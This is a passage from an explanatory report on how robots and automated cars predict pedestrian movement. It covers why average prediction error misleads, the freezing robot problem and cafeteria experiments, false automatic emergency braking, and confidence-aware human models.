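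The driving score also can't show which predictor would prevent the most injuries, because it is a plain average of safety, speed and smoothness. The braking threshold worked out earlier, by contrast, was based on a collision being 1,000 times worse than a needless stop. The score's safety measure counts moments when the car came within a meter of someone, because the sophisticated planner rarely hit anything.

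Poddar and colleagues tested a real self-balancing robot, made by Honda, in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 meters. In the cooperative condition, three people crossed the space normally. In the aggressive condition, one person walked straight ahead and left the robot to do all the avoiding. In the distracted condition, one person set off and then quickly turned back. The robot predicted people's movements using constant velocity, Social GAN with one guess, or Social GAN with 20 guesses. Each predictor was tested in 20 cooperative, 10 aggressive, and 10 distracted trials, for a total of 120 trials across the three predictors.

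With 20 guesses, Social GAN had the lowest average error in every condition. Among cooperative walkers, its error was 0.26 meters, compared with 0.39 for constant velocity. The errors were 0.28 and 0.33 meters with the aggressive walker, and 0.35 and 0.46 with the distracted one. Yet the robot's closest distance to people and its time to reach the goal did not differ significantly between predictors. With a single guess, Social GAN did worse than constant velocity in both uncooperative conditions, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from having 20 guesses.

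Ten trials per condition could easily be too few to detect a modest benefit, and Poddar and colleagues did find that lower error was loosely associated with more distance and quicker trips. They suspect that even their best predictor was too inaccurate for such a tight space. The robot also planned only one second ahead, and with cooperative walkers, the final errors of the best and worst predictors over that second differed by about 26 centimeters. Some participants said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with Social GAN, a difference that distance and travel time would not measure.

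The 2026 experiment by Stratton and colleagues followed up this result on a larger scale, with 80 people at two sites. Pairs of participants built towers of blocks around a square 3.5 meters wide while a robot drove back and forth between their tables. The robot either ignored people, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would keep moving at a constant velocity, predicted their movements with the transformer network, or used a planner that expects people to cooperate. Lower prediction error was associated with slightly lower productivity for the people and the team, and had no significant relationship with the discomfort or workload people reported.

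The robot's top speed was 0.3 meters per second, less than a quarter of walking pace. People could easily work around its mistakes, so the experiment can't show that bad forecasts are harmless in a car. It does help explain why average error is a poor guide. Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with the same average error varied widely in how wrong they were about a person's speed and how directly the person walked.

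An error in predicting someone's walking speed can be dangerous or harmless, depending on whether the forecast is too slow or too fast. Suppose a woman walking at 1.4 meters per second is 2.8 meters from the point where her path crosses a robot's, and the robot would need 2.5 seconds to get across and out of her way. She will arrive in 2 seconds, so the robot should wait. Forecasts of 1.9 and 0.9 meters per second have the same average and final errors, but they lead the robot to act differently. At 1.9 meters per second, her predicted arrival is in 1.5 seconds, and the robot waits. At 0.9 meters per second, it is in 3.1 seconds, so the robot sets off and is still in the way when she gets there.

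### Runners and other people the data miss

Average error also depends on who is in the recordings. Suppose one track in 200 belongs to a wheelchair user, and a predictor's average error is 1.2 meters for wheelchair users and 0.4 meters for everyone else. The overall average is 0.404 meters. Closing the gap would lower that average by 4 millimeters, too little to show when results are rounded to the nearest centimeter. A statistical guarantee that holds only on average can hide the same gap. Reporting each group's error separately would reveal the gap, but only with enough data, and at one in 200, the 1,950 pedestrians in the standard recordings would include about ten wheelchair users.

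Runners are a larger group, and an experiment by researchers in Glasgow and at KAIST in South Korea found that they cross roads differently from walkers. For *Running into Traffic* (2026), Al-Taie, Goodge and colleagues had 24 people cross a virtual junction outdoors while wearing an augmented-reality headset. Each person walked across six times and ran across six times. A simulated driverless car approached at 48 km/h and either yielded or kept going, sometimes with lights to signal which it would do.

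Participants averaged 1.75 meters per second when walking and 2.62 when running (η² = 0.6, where 1 would mean that walking or running explained all the variation in speed). They stopped 163 times in 144 walking trials and 63 times in 144 running trials. Running also considerably raised the workload they reported (η² = 0.37), but had smaller effects on how risky and how safe the crossing felt (0.06 and 0.09).

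The virtual car hit participants three times, all in the 72 trials in which someone ran and the car did not yield. One runner misjudged what the car would do. In the other two collisions, the car's lights were red, and the runners understood that it would not stop but sped up to get across ahead of it. Three collisions are too few to estimate a rate, and people may take more chances with a car that can't hurt them. But the stops show the same difference in behavior with far more data.

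Some of the human models described earlier would mispredict the people in this study. The average walker moved as fast as Helbing and Molnár's speed cap allows, and after two seconds the average runner would be about 1.8 meters outside the reachable set computed from that cap. A model trained on walkers could also learn that people usually stop for a car that keeps coming, and wrongly expect runners to do the same. The car's lights began to signal its intention at 15 meters, and a car travelling at 48 km/h needs almost 13 meters to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If its software expects a runner to stop, it has less than a fifth of a second at that distance to detect that she won't and start braking.

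University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026) goes further and states that developers have largely trained automated vehicles to expect the more cautious behavior of walkers. The experiment did not test any vehicle's predictor, so it can't confirm this claim or show how much larger prediction errors are for runners than for walkers. Its participants were mostly young, averaging 25 years old, and all had running experience. Al-Taie and colleagues suggest studying children, older adults and runners with accessibility needs next, and repeating the study in other countries, where traffic habits differ.

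The network's failure in the Hotel scene is a small warning about unfamiliar places. Switching to relative movements fixed most of that failure, and rotating the training paths helped a little more, both without new recordings. But neither change can teach the network about a pedestrian habit that is missing from the recordings, such as crossing one lane at a time through moving traffic.

### Do people walk around robots as they do around each other?

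Most pedestrian recordings show people walking among other people. When two walkers are about to cross paths, the one on course to arrive first usually passes first, and both adjust slightly to widen the gap. Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, tested whether this holds when one of the two is a robot. Seven volunteers walked across a gymnasium while a wheeled robot, 1.42 meters tall, crossed in front of them in a straight line at 1.4 meters per second, never reacting to them.

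In 70 of the 243 trials (29 percent), a person who was on course to pass first slowed down or changed direction and let the robot go ahead. Nobody did the opposite. People gave way in 40 percent of the 174 trials in which they were on course to pass first, mainly when the margin was small, with a median predicted gap of about 0.3 meters. A predictor that had learned from human encounters would have forecast the wrong order in many of these trials.

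The experiment could not show whether people were wary of the machine itself or of anything that did not adjust. Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2018), in *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, therefore repeated it with the same type of robot, now programmed to avoid people as a human walker would. Ten new volunteers completed 279 trials, and the crossing order stayed the same in 91 percent of them. People gave up their lead in 22 trials, or 13 percent of those in which they had one. The robot looked no more human than before, so its behavior probably accounted for most of the difference. However, the new instructions implied that the robot might adapt to the participants, which could also have made them bolder.

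In the tower-building experiment, people gave way to the robot less than they do to each other. Stratton and colleagues calculated how much each party did to avoid a coming collision, and the robot did significantly more than the people at both sites. In Michigan the people's average contribution was slightly negative, so their movements tended to make a collision more likely. The researchers suspect that the Michigan robot was easy to ignore because it was small. Yet the gymnasium robot, which people did give way to, was almost exactly as tall and as heavy. It moved nearly five times as fast and did not react, which may matter more than size. Recordings of people among people would have missed both the extra caution in the gymnasium and the indifference here. Because these differences run in opposite directions, a designer can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment.

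### Errors that change the action in time

The harm from a forecasting error depends on what the agent does because of it. Let *a* be the action the planner chooses from its forecast, *a*\* the action it would have chosen had it known what the person would do, and *L* the loss that follows from each. The cost of the error is

*L*(*a*) − *L*(*a*\*).

This is zero whenever the forecast leads to the same action as the truth would have. With the earlier braking threshold of 0.001, the car brakes whether it estimates the probability as 0.2 or as the true 0.6. The model that had no term for stepping out made a much smaller absolute error, but that error kept the car from braking.

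The danger of a wrong forecast depends as much on when it is corrected as on how large the error is. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 4.8 seconds to reach a pedestrian's path 67 meters away. Braking at 7 m/s², it can stop in about 14 meters, so the software has about 3.8 seconds to correct a wrong forecast and still avoid a collision. If the correction comes half a second after that, the car reaches the pedestrian's path at about 35 km/h, even if it brakes fully from that moment. In Tempe, the correct forecast came about a second too late for the car to stop within Uber's limits.

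Researchers have tried to measure prediction errors by their effect on the car's plan. Tran and colleagues describe one measure that compares the plan a car makes from its own perception with the plan it would make from the true scene. Another gives more weight to road users who cause the car to react. Both rely on recordings in which nobody responds to the car. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, counting errors only for road users who could affect the car's plan reduced the mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving performance by less than a fifth. Measuring errors while the car drove using the predictor removed most of the mismatch.

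Overestimating a danger is also a problem, because it can make a car brake hard for someone who was never going to step into the road.

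## How can caution itself make people worse off?

In a crowd, a robot that overestimates danger can run out of paths it rates as safe. It then stops in people's way or takes a long detour, and either can be riskier than driving straight through. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. An overcautious car can also brake hard when there is no hazard, which risks a rear-end collision if another car is following closely.

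### How a robot runs out of safe paths

Forecasts become less certain further into the future. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, illustrates this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. Each new measurement narrows the filter's estimate of where a person is, but a forecast has no new measurements, so its uncertainty grows with each step ahead.

Suppose the software's error in a person's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 meters in each direction, and its error in her velocity has one of 0.3 meters per second. After *t* seconds, the variance of her predicted position in each direction is

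σ² = 0.1² + (0.3*t*)²,

and the circle that contains her with 95 percent probability has an area of about 18.8σ². That comes to 1.9 square meters after one second, 7 after two seconds and 27 after four.

Suppose a robot has to cross a floor of 20 square meters with five people on it. One second ahead, their circles cover less than half the floor. Two seconds ahead, the circles add up to 35 square meters, and even with some overlap there may be no gap between them. Four seconds ahead, one person's circle is larger than the floor. A planner that rejects every path through a circle then has no path left, although the five people together will occupy only about one square meter at any moment.

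Engineers first tried to reduce the predicted uncertainty about where people would walk. Some built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others held the predicted uncertainty at a small constant value because they expected the robot to replan before the errors mattered. Trautman accepts that this works when the crowd is sparse enough.

### Why perfect predictions of individuals are not enough

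Trautman and Krause argued that the robot could still freeze if it knew exactly where each person was going to walk. Let *r* be the robot's path, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the known paths of *n* people, and *c* a cost that counts the length of the robot's path and any collisions. The planner then has to find the *r* that minimizes

*c*(*r*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

with all the other paths already fixed. Adding a person to the floor never opens up space and often removes some, so the cheapest path gets more expensive as the crowd grows. Uncertainty about the paths can only raise the cost further.

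If a robot's planner treats people's paths as fixed, the robot has to go all the way around three friends walking toward it shoulder to shoulder, even if they would gladly make room. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. Tracks from the same run show people passing between one another. The forecast that the friends will keep walking side by side may be right as long as the robot stays back, but the planner must also predict what they would do if the robot came forward.

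Trautman concludes that the minimum cost grows without limit as people's paths fill the floor, but the argument is incomplete because two people can cross the same spot at different times. A route may therefore stay open longer than a drawing of all the paths suggests. How soon a robot with perfect forecasts would freeze depends on the crowd.

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot and the people together. Their model begins with a separate probability distribution for each path, including the robot's own, and multiplies them by an interaction factor ψ:

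*P*(*r*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ∝ ψ(*r*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) · *P*(*r*) · *P*(*x*₁) ⋯ *P*(*x*ₙ).

For every pair of paths at every moment, ψ includes the term 1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²), where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly the model penalizes closeness. With α at 0.99, the term is 0.01 when *d* is zero, 0.40 when *d* is *h* and 0.87 when *d* is 2*h*. Combinations of paths in which people collide therefore become very improbable, and those in which they make room for each other become more probable.

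Suppose the robot and a woman are on course to pass too close and need another 0.6 meters between them. If the model assigns equal uncertainty to both paths, the most probable way to gain that distance is for each to move over by 0.3 meters. If it assigns less uncertainty to her path than to the robot's, the robot moves more. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths, has the robot take the first step of its path, and recalculates when new measurements arrive.

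### The cafeteria experiments

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the joint model in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, with five to thirty people present. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports 488 runs, collected over about three months from around 800 attempts. In each run, a wheeled robot tried to travel 6 meters through a 20-square-meter area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the software selected the five people most likely to collide with the robot for the planner to consider. Customers barely noticed the first version of the robot when the crowd was denser than 0.3 people per square meter, so the researchers built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

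They compared a noncooperative planner, which predicted each person's movement separately, with two versions of the joint model. One version assumed each person had a single known destination, while the other allowed for several, such as the different food counters. If the robot came within a meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision, an operator stopped the robot, and the run counted as unsafe.

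The noncooperative planner happened to encounter denser crowds than the joint planners. The last column of the table corrects for this by weighting each planner's unsafe rate at each density by how often the noncooperative planner encountered that density.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe share | Unsafe share at equal densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 80 | 63% | 63% |
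| Joint, one destination | 89 | 25 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint, several destinations | 108 | 21 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues conclude from the raw shares that modeling cooperation can improve safety by a factor of up to 3.3. At equal crowd densities the factor is about 2, which is still a large improvement. However, the corrected figures depend on few runs in dense crowds. The planner with several destinations had only 21 runs in the four densest bands combined.

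The noncooperative planner's caution made it unsafe. When it found no safe way through the crowd, it tried to creep along the walls, but the robot's movements were too imprecise to do that without risking a collision. More than half of its runs were unsafe at densities as low as 0.3 people per square meter.

A fourth planner drove straight toward the goal and slowed or stopped whenever a collision seemed likely. It was always safe by design, but above 0.55 people per square meter it stood still and waited for the crowd to thin. Trautman and colleagues point out that people can't easily tell whether a stationary robot is waiting for them or switched off. People who learn that a robot always stops may also start taking advantage of it.

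The team describes the joint planner with several destinations as performing comparably with human remote operators at densities near 1 person per square meter, but the similarity was in travel time. In the two densest bands, all five of the planner's runs were unsafe, while the operators' runs counted as safe by definition. A team member also walked within a few meters of the robot on every run, which probably affected how customers moved. Because the team tried to keep conditions the same for every planner, this is a bigger problem for predicting how a robot would do alone than for comparing the planners.

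### When people do not make room

A robot can also wrongly expect people to cooperate. Trautman considered a model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot takes, and rejected it because it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous. The joint model also starts by expecting cooperation, but as the robot gets closer to someone who is not giving way, measurements of her path outweigh that expectation and the robot goes around her.

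This correction takes time. Suppose the software starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a woman walking toward the robot will step aside, and each half-second she keeps walking straight doubles the odds that she won't. After two seconds, the odds are 16 to 9 that she won't. If she walks at 1.4 meters per second and the robot moves at 0.3, they are then 3.4 meters closer together. The cafeteria robot could stop in half a second, so it could tolerate the delay. A car at 50 km/h would travel 28 meters in those two seconds and need about 14 more to stop, braking at 7 m/s², so its software would have to start revising the odds more than 40 meters away from her.

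Trautman and colleagues saw something like this failure when they tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, a forerunner of the ORCA rule that splits responsibility for avoiding a collision. The robot did not respond to a single person walking straight at it. They blamed noisy tracking, but also objected that the method assumes everyone chooses a velocity in a set way, which people do not do. At both sites of the 2026 tower-building experiment described earlier, the robot did more of the avoiding than the people did. A planner that relied on an even split there would have overestimated how much people would do to avoid a collision.

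### Other ways to unfreeze a robot

Later researchers tried to reduce freezing while relying less on a model of cooperation. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to train software that turns laser scans directly into speed and steering commands. The software doesn't explicitly forecast where each person will go, so no predicted regions can fill the floor. Any expectation that people will make room comes from training and is hard to inspect. A dense crowd can also block a robot's view of the landmarks it uses to locate itself, a problem that didn't show up in the cafeteria because of the overhead cameras there. Fan and colleagues' robot then heads for a place with distinctive corners, where it can find its position again.

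Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) designed *Frozone* to keep a robot out of places where it would freeze. It identifies pedestrians crossing the robot's path from either side and predicts where each will be a short time later. It then draws the smallest convex shape around those positions and turns the robot just far enough to avoid it. They report over 80 percent less freezing than with earlier methods in challenging scenarios, and success rates up to 50 percent higher.

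Frozone does not rely on people cooperating, so it should fail less badly when they don't. But Sathyamoorthy and colleagues designed it for crowds of up to about 1 person per square meter, and acknowledge that beyond a certain density a robot can hardly avoid freezing altogether without people's help. Frozone also relies on a model of human behavior, in which everyone prefers to walk at 1.3 meters per second and slows down when there is less space ahead. It would predict that the average runner in the Glasgow experiment would cover only half her actual distance.

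None of these methods helps much when people are standing still with their backs to the robot. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot in a Semi-Static and Crowded Environment* (Cruz-Maya, 2020) describes programming the humanoid robot Pepper to reach out and touch a person's hand in that situation. An earlier version asked aloud for permission to pass, but people might not hear it at a noisy party. Touch avoids that problem, but it can bother or startle people in a new way. The hand detector was also unreliable, with an average precision of 0.27, where 1 is perfect.

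### A rescue robot that changed course too often

Robots can also freeze by switching back and forth between two plans and completing neither. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describes an example from an experiment with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu. A small wheeled robot used a simulation of itself and its surroundings to predict the results of each possible action. A second robot stood in for a person and drove toward a virtual hole that it could not detect. If the person would be equally safe whatever the first robot did, the first robot only had to keep itself safe. Otherwise, it had to choose the action least dangerous to the person, even if that meant risking a collision.

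*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives example scores for the outcomes, where higher scores are worse: 0 if the person is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Moving to intercept the person then scores at most 4, while carrying on scores 10. In the trials with one stand-in for a person, the robot moved into the stand-in's path every time, and the stand-in's own collision avoidance turned it away from the hole.

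The researchers then added a second stand-in heading for the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield notes that there was clearly time to save one. In the failed runs, the robot detected one stand-in in danger and set off toward it, then almost immediately detected the other and changed course. This delay gave both time to reach the hole.

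The example scores show why the choice was so unstable. Going to either stand-in carries a penalty of 4 for a collision and 10 for the other's fall, a total of 14, while ignoring both carries a penalty of 20. Acting is clearly better than not acting, but the two stand-ins are tied. The real robot used a weighted sum that also included distances, so a slight change in anyone's position could change which stand-in it chose. According to Dennis and colleagues, it took the action with the highest score, and none of the terms they list gave extra weight to finishing a rescue it had begun.

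Even a brief change of course can be fatal. Suppose the robot stands midway between two people, needs 2 seconds to reach either, and has 2.5 seconds before both fall. If it drives toward one for 0.3 seconds and then turns back, it reaches the other after 2.6 seconds, too late to help.

The robot had a good model of the stand-ins, which were machines with simple programs, and it correctly predicted that both would fall, so the failures didn't come from bad predictions. With a rule to pick one at random and stick with the choice, the robot would probably have saved at least one in most of the 14 failed runs. The researchers had left out any rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. A robot that commits to a rescue also needs a way to abandon it if the person turns out not to be in danger, and real people are harder to predict than these stand-ins.

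Dennis and colleagues later rebuilt the experiment as a computer model on a grid of 25 squares and checked every possible sequence of events. They proved that if the robot detected a person in danger and had a safe path to that person, the person never fell. In their model, though, the robot could move to any square in one time step, so the proof doesn't account for the delay from changing course that caused the failures in the physical experiment.

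### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. It is standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, and most figures on needless braking come from these vehicles rather than from robotaxis. Uber suppressed braking for a second in its test cars because it feared that false alarms would cause needless braking.

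Needless braking is dangerous mainly because the car behind may not stop in time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 72 km/h, 20 meters apart, and the one in front brakes at 7 m/s² for no reason. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the cars still collide at a relative speed of about 38 km/h. But if the software cancels the braking after half a second, the gap shrinks by only about 4 meters before the driver behind reacts. How long needless braking lasts can therefore matter as much as how often it happens.

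The car behind also changes the braking threshold worked out earlier, which was based on a pedestrian collision being 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Suppose that car is following so closely that one needless stop in 100 causes a rear-end crash, and that such a crash is a tenth as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Each needless stop then carries an added expected harm of a thousandth of a pedestrian collision. This doubles the harm of a needless stop and raises the threshold from about 0.001 to 0.002. The automated car should still brake for very small risks, but it has good reason to consider what is behind it.

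The largest set of US complaints concerns Honda. AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* describes an investigation of nearly 3 million vehicles. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about them, with 47 reports of crashes and 112 of injuries. NHTSA (2024) lists 93 incidents with injuries, and the counts may differ because some incidents injured more than one person. A separate investigation covers 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, for which NHTSA counts 475 reports, three crashes, eight injuries and no deaths.

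The Insight and Passport had nearly four times as many complaints per vehicle as the CR-V and Accord, the models in the larger investigation, but fewer crash reports per vehicle. Three crashes are too few to conclude much from the difference in crash reports. Complaints are also a poor measure of false activations, because many drivers never report them and some may report braking that was justified.

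NHTSA projected in 2024, however, that its new braking standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent about 24,000 injuries a year. If 280 million vehicles, roughly the number in the United States, produced injury reports at the same rate as the 3 million Hondas, there would be about 10,500 reports. NHTSA had been collecting the complaints for more than two years, so that is at most about 5,200 a year. Actual injuries would have to be four to five times as common as reported ones to cancel out the projected reduction in injuries. Some injuries certainly go unreported, but NHTSA investigated these Hondas because they drew so many complaints, so applying their rate to every car probably overstates the harm.

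The comparison favors automatic braking overall, but it doesn't show whether braking for pedestrians is worth the false alarms. The 24,000 injuries are a forecast, and they include rear-end crashes between vehicles, of which US police recorded nearly 2.2 million in 2019, according to NHTSA. Pedestrians are also harder to predict than a car stopped ahead, so false activations may be more common in pedestrian braking, but the Honda figures don't separate those from false activations in braking for vehicles.

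NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) addresses both kinds of error. It requires automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians on all new light vehicles, and it includes two tests for false activation. These tests can catch a system that brakes needlessly in the tested situations, but they provide little evidence of how often it will do so over years of ordinary driving.

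On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. A carmaker could try to fix this by making the system brake earlier and on weaker evidence, but that would tend to cause more false activations. The agency has also asked for data on false activations, including the risks of unexpected braking.

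## How can a robot tell that its model of a person is wrong?

Fisac and colleagues developed software that compares each movement a person makes with what its model of the person predicted. While the predictions are accurate, the robot plans around a narrow forecast. When the person moves in ways the model rated improbable, the software widens the forecast and the robot keeps farther away. They wanted to keep the robot from freezing, as it can if it prepares for everything people might do, without having it rely on a single forecast and risk hitting someone who departs from it.

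### The noisily rational model

The method builds on the noisily rational model, in which a person usually, but not always, takes the step that best serves her goal. Let *x* be her position, *u* a possible next step and *Q*(*x*, *u*) a score for that step. The model gives the step the probability

*P*(*u* | *x*; β) = exp(β*Q*(*x*, *u*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*x*, *u*′)),

where the sum covers every step *u*′ she could take. For the quadcopter, *Q* is minus the length of the step, minus the distance that would then remain to the goal. A detour therefore scores lower than a direct step.

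β sets how strongly the probabilities favor high scores. At β = 0 every step is equally likely, and as β grows, the best step becomes almost certain. Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient, because a low value describes someone who seems to ignore her own goal.

Fisac and colleagues interpret β differently. Suppose a woman walks around a puddle of coffee that is missing from the robot's map. Her detour is sensible, but it scores badly under the robot's model, so a low β fits it best. If the map included the coffee, a high β would fit the same walk. They call β *model confidence* because its value depends on the model as much as on the woman.

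The robot cannot observe β directly. Its software keeps a probability *b*(β) for each of about ten possible values and updates them after every step by Bayes' rule:

*b*ₙₑₓₜ(β) = *P*(*u* | *x*; β) *b*(β) / Σ *P*(*u* | *x*; β′) *b*(β′).

The software raises the probability of the β values under which the observed step was likely and lowers the probability of the others. The forecast averages the predictions for all the values, weighted by these probabilities, so it spreads out in every direction when low values of β have most of the probability. If the robot does not know where the person is going, the software can run the same update on every combination of β and destination.

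### One sideways step

Suppose a woman is 5 meters from a known goal and takes one 1-meter step each second, in one of four directions. A step toward the goal leaves her 4 meters away and scores −5. A sideways step leaves her √26 meters away, or about 5.1 meters.

| Step | Score | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | −5.0 | 0.99997 | 0.263 |
| Left | −6.1 | 0.000017 | 0.249 |
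| Right | −6.1 | 0.000017 | 0.249 |
| Away from the goal | −7.0 | 0.000000002 | 0.238 |

Let the software consider only these two values of β, starting from equal odds, and call the probability of β = 10 its confidence. If her first step is to the left, confidence falls to

0.000017 / (0.000017 + 0.249) ≈ 0.00007.

The forecast for her next step is then almost even across the four directions.

Now suppose she first takes ten steps toward the goal. For simplicity, assume the goal always stays 5 meters ahead of her. Each straight step multiplies the odds in favor of β = 10 by about 3.8, so ten of them bring the odds to about 620,000 to 1. A step to the left then cuts the odds to 42 to 1, which still leaves confidence at about 0.98. The forecast probability of another step to the left is only 0.6 percent, below the quadcopter's 1 percent collision limit, so the planner could send the quadcopter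 to the spot she is about to reach.

A second step to the left would lower confidence to 0.003. But the longer she has walked straight, the longer confidence takes to fall, because each sideways step cancels only about seven straight ones. After a hundred straight steps, it would take fourteen sideways steps to lower confidence below one half.

Fisac and colleagues avoid this by letting old evidence fade. They assume β can change over time, so between observations their software moves the probabilities slightly back toward equality. Suppose it mixes 95 percent of the current probabilities with 5 percent of even odds before each step. Confidence then levels off at about 0.99 over the ten straight steps, and one sideways step cuts it to 0.002. If she turns back toward the goal, three straight steps restore it to above one half. Faster fading would speed up both changes, but it would also lower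 the highest confidence the robot could reach with someone who walks predictably.

### The coffee-spill experiment

Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people, with 16 walks in each of three settings. They then replayed each recording while simulating a quadcopter flying to its own goal. One version of the robot estimated β as it flew, and two others kept it fixed, one at 10 and the other at 0.05. They measured how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long it took to arrive.

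In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about. All three versions performed about equally well on both measures, so estimating β neither helped nor hurt here. The researchers had expected the robot with β fixed at 0.05 to be slower, but it was not.

The second setting added a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while both fixed versions came closer. It also reached its goal sooner than they did.

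In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. The adaptive robot was several seconds faster, but all three versions came about equally close to people. Only one of the three settings therefore showed a clear gain in safety. The lack of a safety gain in the third setting is more important because Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will rarely know all of people's goals.

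The robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people at the coffee spill than the adaptive one did, which is also odd. This may be because a low β makes the model predict aimless wandering. The model treats each step as a new, nearly random choice, so in the four-direction example it gives four steps to the left in a row a probability of about 0.4 percent. But a person heading for an unlisted destination walks steadily in one direction, and a robot with a 1 percent limit could ignore that path even at its lowest confidence.

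The two fixed values were at opposite extremes, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit a sensible middle value would have given without adapting. The people's movements were also replayed from recordings, so they could not react to the quadcopter. The team also flew a small real drone around a walking person, but only as a demonstration.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The method assumes that the person does not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues argue that this is cautious, because a person who also avoids the robot only makes a collision less likely. But her reaction can distort the confidence estimate. If she steps aside to let the robot pass, the step doesn't fit the model, so confidence falls and the robot gives her more room. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) replaces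 the assumption with a model in which the person and the robot influence each other, and estimates that influence along with the person's rationality. On recorded traffic, the resulting safety monitor was less conservative than traditional methods.

The planner tends to underestimate the chance of a collision. Calculating that chance over a whole flight takes too long, so the planner uses the chance at the most dangerous moment. If a path has a 0.9 percent chance of a collision at each of five moments, the planner treats the total chance as 0.9 percent and accepts the path. The true chance could be as high as 4.5 percent, though it may be much closer to 0.9 percent because someone in the way at one moment is often still in the way at the next. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge the underestimate and rely on frequent replanning to correct it, which works only while the robot still has room to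 react.

The most serious limitation for a vehicle is that confidence in the model falls only after the person has done something unexpected. The woman in the earlier example is standing 1.86 meters from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A model that predicts she will stay put matches her behavior perfectly until she steps out. At 1.4 meters per second, she reaches the car's path in 1.3 seconds. If the car would reach that point at the same moment, it is 18.5 meters away when she sets off, and it needs almost 14 meters to stop when braking at 7 m/s². That leaves the software a third of a second to lower its confidence and start braking, less than the 0.4 seconds between measurements in the standard recordings.

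A running check on predictions would have suited the Tempe crash better, because the woman there had been walking for several seconds. But it would have worked only if the software had kept the record of her past positions each time it reclassified her.

### What one number leaves out

A low β shows that the model fits badly, but not why. The person may be avoiding an obstacle, heading for an unlisted place or looking at her phone, and each of these requires a different forecast. The best-fitting β can also be fairly high even when the model is wrong.

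The earlier walker heads 5 degrees left of straight ahead, but the model allows only two distant destinations, 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right. She is always 25 degrees off the direct line to the left one. If the software estimates β from her 1-meter steps, the best-fitting value is about 5.6, which is closer to the confident setting of 10 than to 0.05. With that value, the model fits her steps reasonably well, and within ten steps the software still becomes nearly certain that she is going to the left destination, although she isn't.

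β represents her constant 25-degree offset as random wobble, which would largely average out. After 9 meters she will be 3.8 meters to the side of the predicted line, but the model predicts a standard deviation of only 1.2 meters. New measurements keep correcting the estimate of her current position, so the forecast for the next second or two remains usable. The longer forecasts that a fast vehicle needs lose the most accuracy.

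The same problem arises when AI models are trained on people's choices between two answers. The usual method assumes one fixed β for all the choices, and so treats systematic bias as random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a separate β for each choice, based on how reliable that choice is likely to be, so that biased choices count for less. This requires some independent indication of which choices are biased, and a robot watching a stranger seldom has one.

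Giving a robot more possible behaviors to consider helps only if the person's actual behavior is among them. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a robot that assists a person by estimating which of several stored patterns of behavior the person is following. According to the paper, the resulting probabilities only compare the stored patterns with one another and cannot identify behavior that matches none of them.

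Bobu and colleagues found both kinds of misleading confidence in experiments with a robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. From these demonstrations, the software estimated which aims each person cared about among efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop, as well as β for each combination of those aims.

In one test, people were trying to keep the cup away from their own bodies, an aim the software did not include. Some of their paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from those the software inferred with high confidence that people were protecting the laptop. In another test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, an aim the software did include. The best path under its formula went straight down and then along the tabletop, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so the software treated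 their demonstrations as noisy and could not clearly identify the aim from a single one. Combining all 12 demonstrations corrected this second error, but in the first test it only reduced the software's confidence that people were protecting the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues add that their method cannot distinguish a missing aim from a fault in the noisily rational formula. The people in the table test knew what they wanted, but the formula predicted that they would pursue it in an unnatural way.

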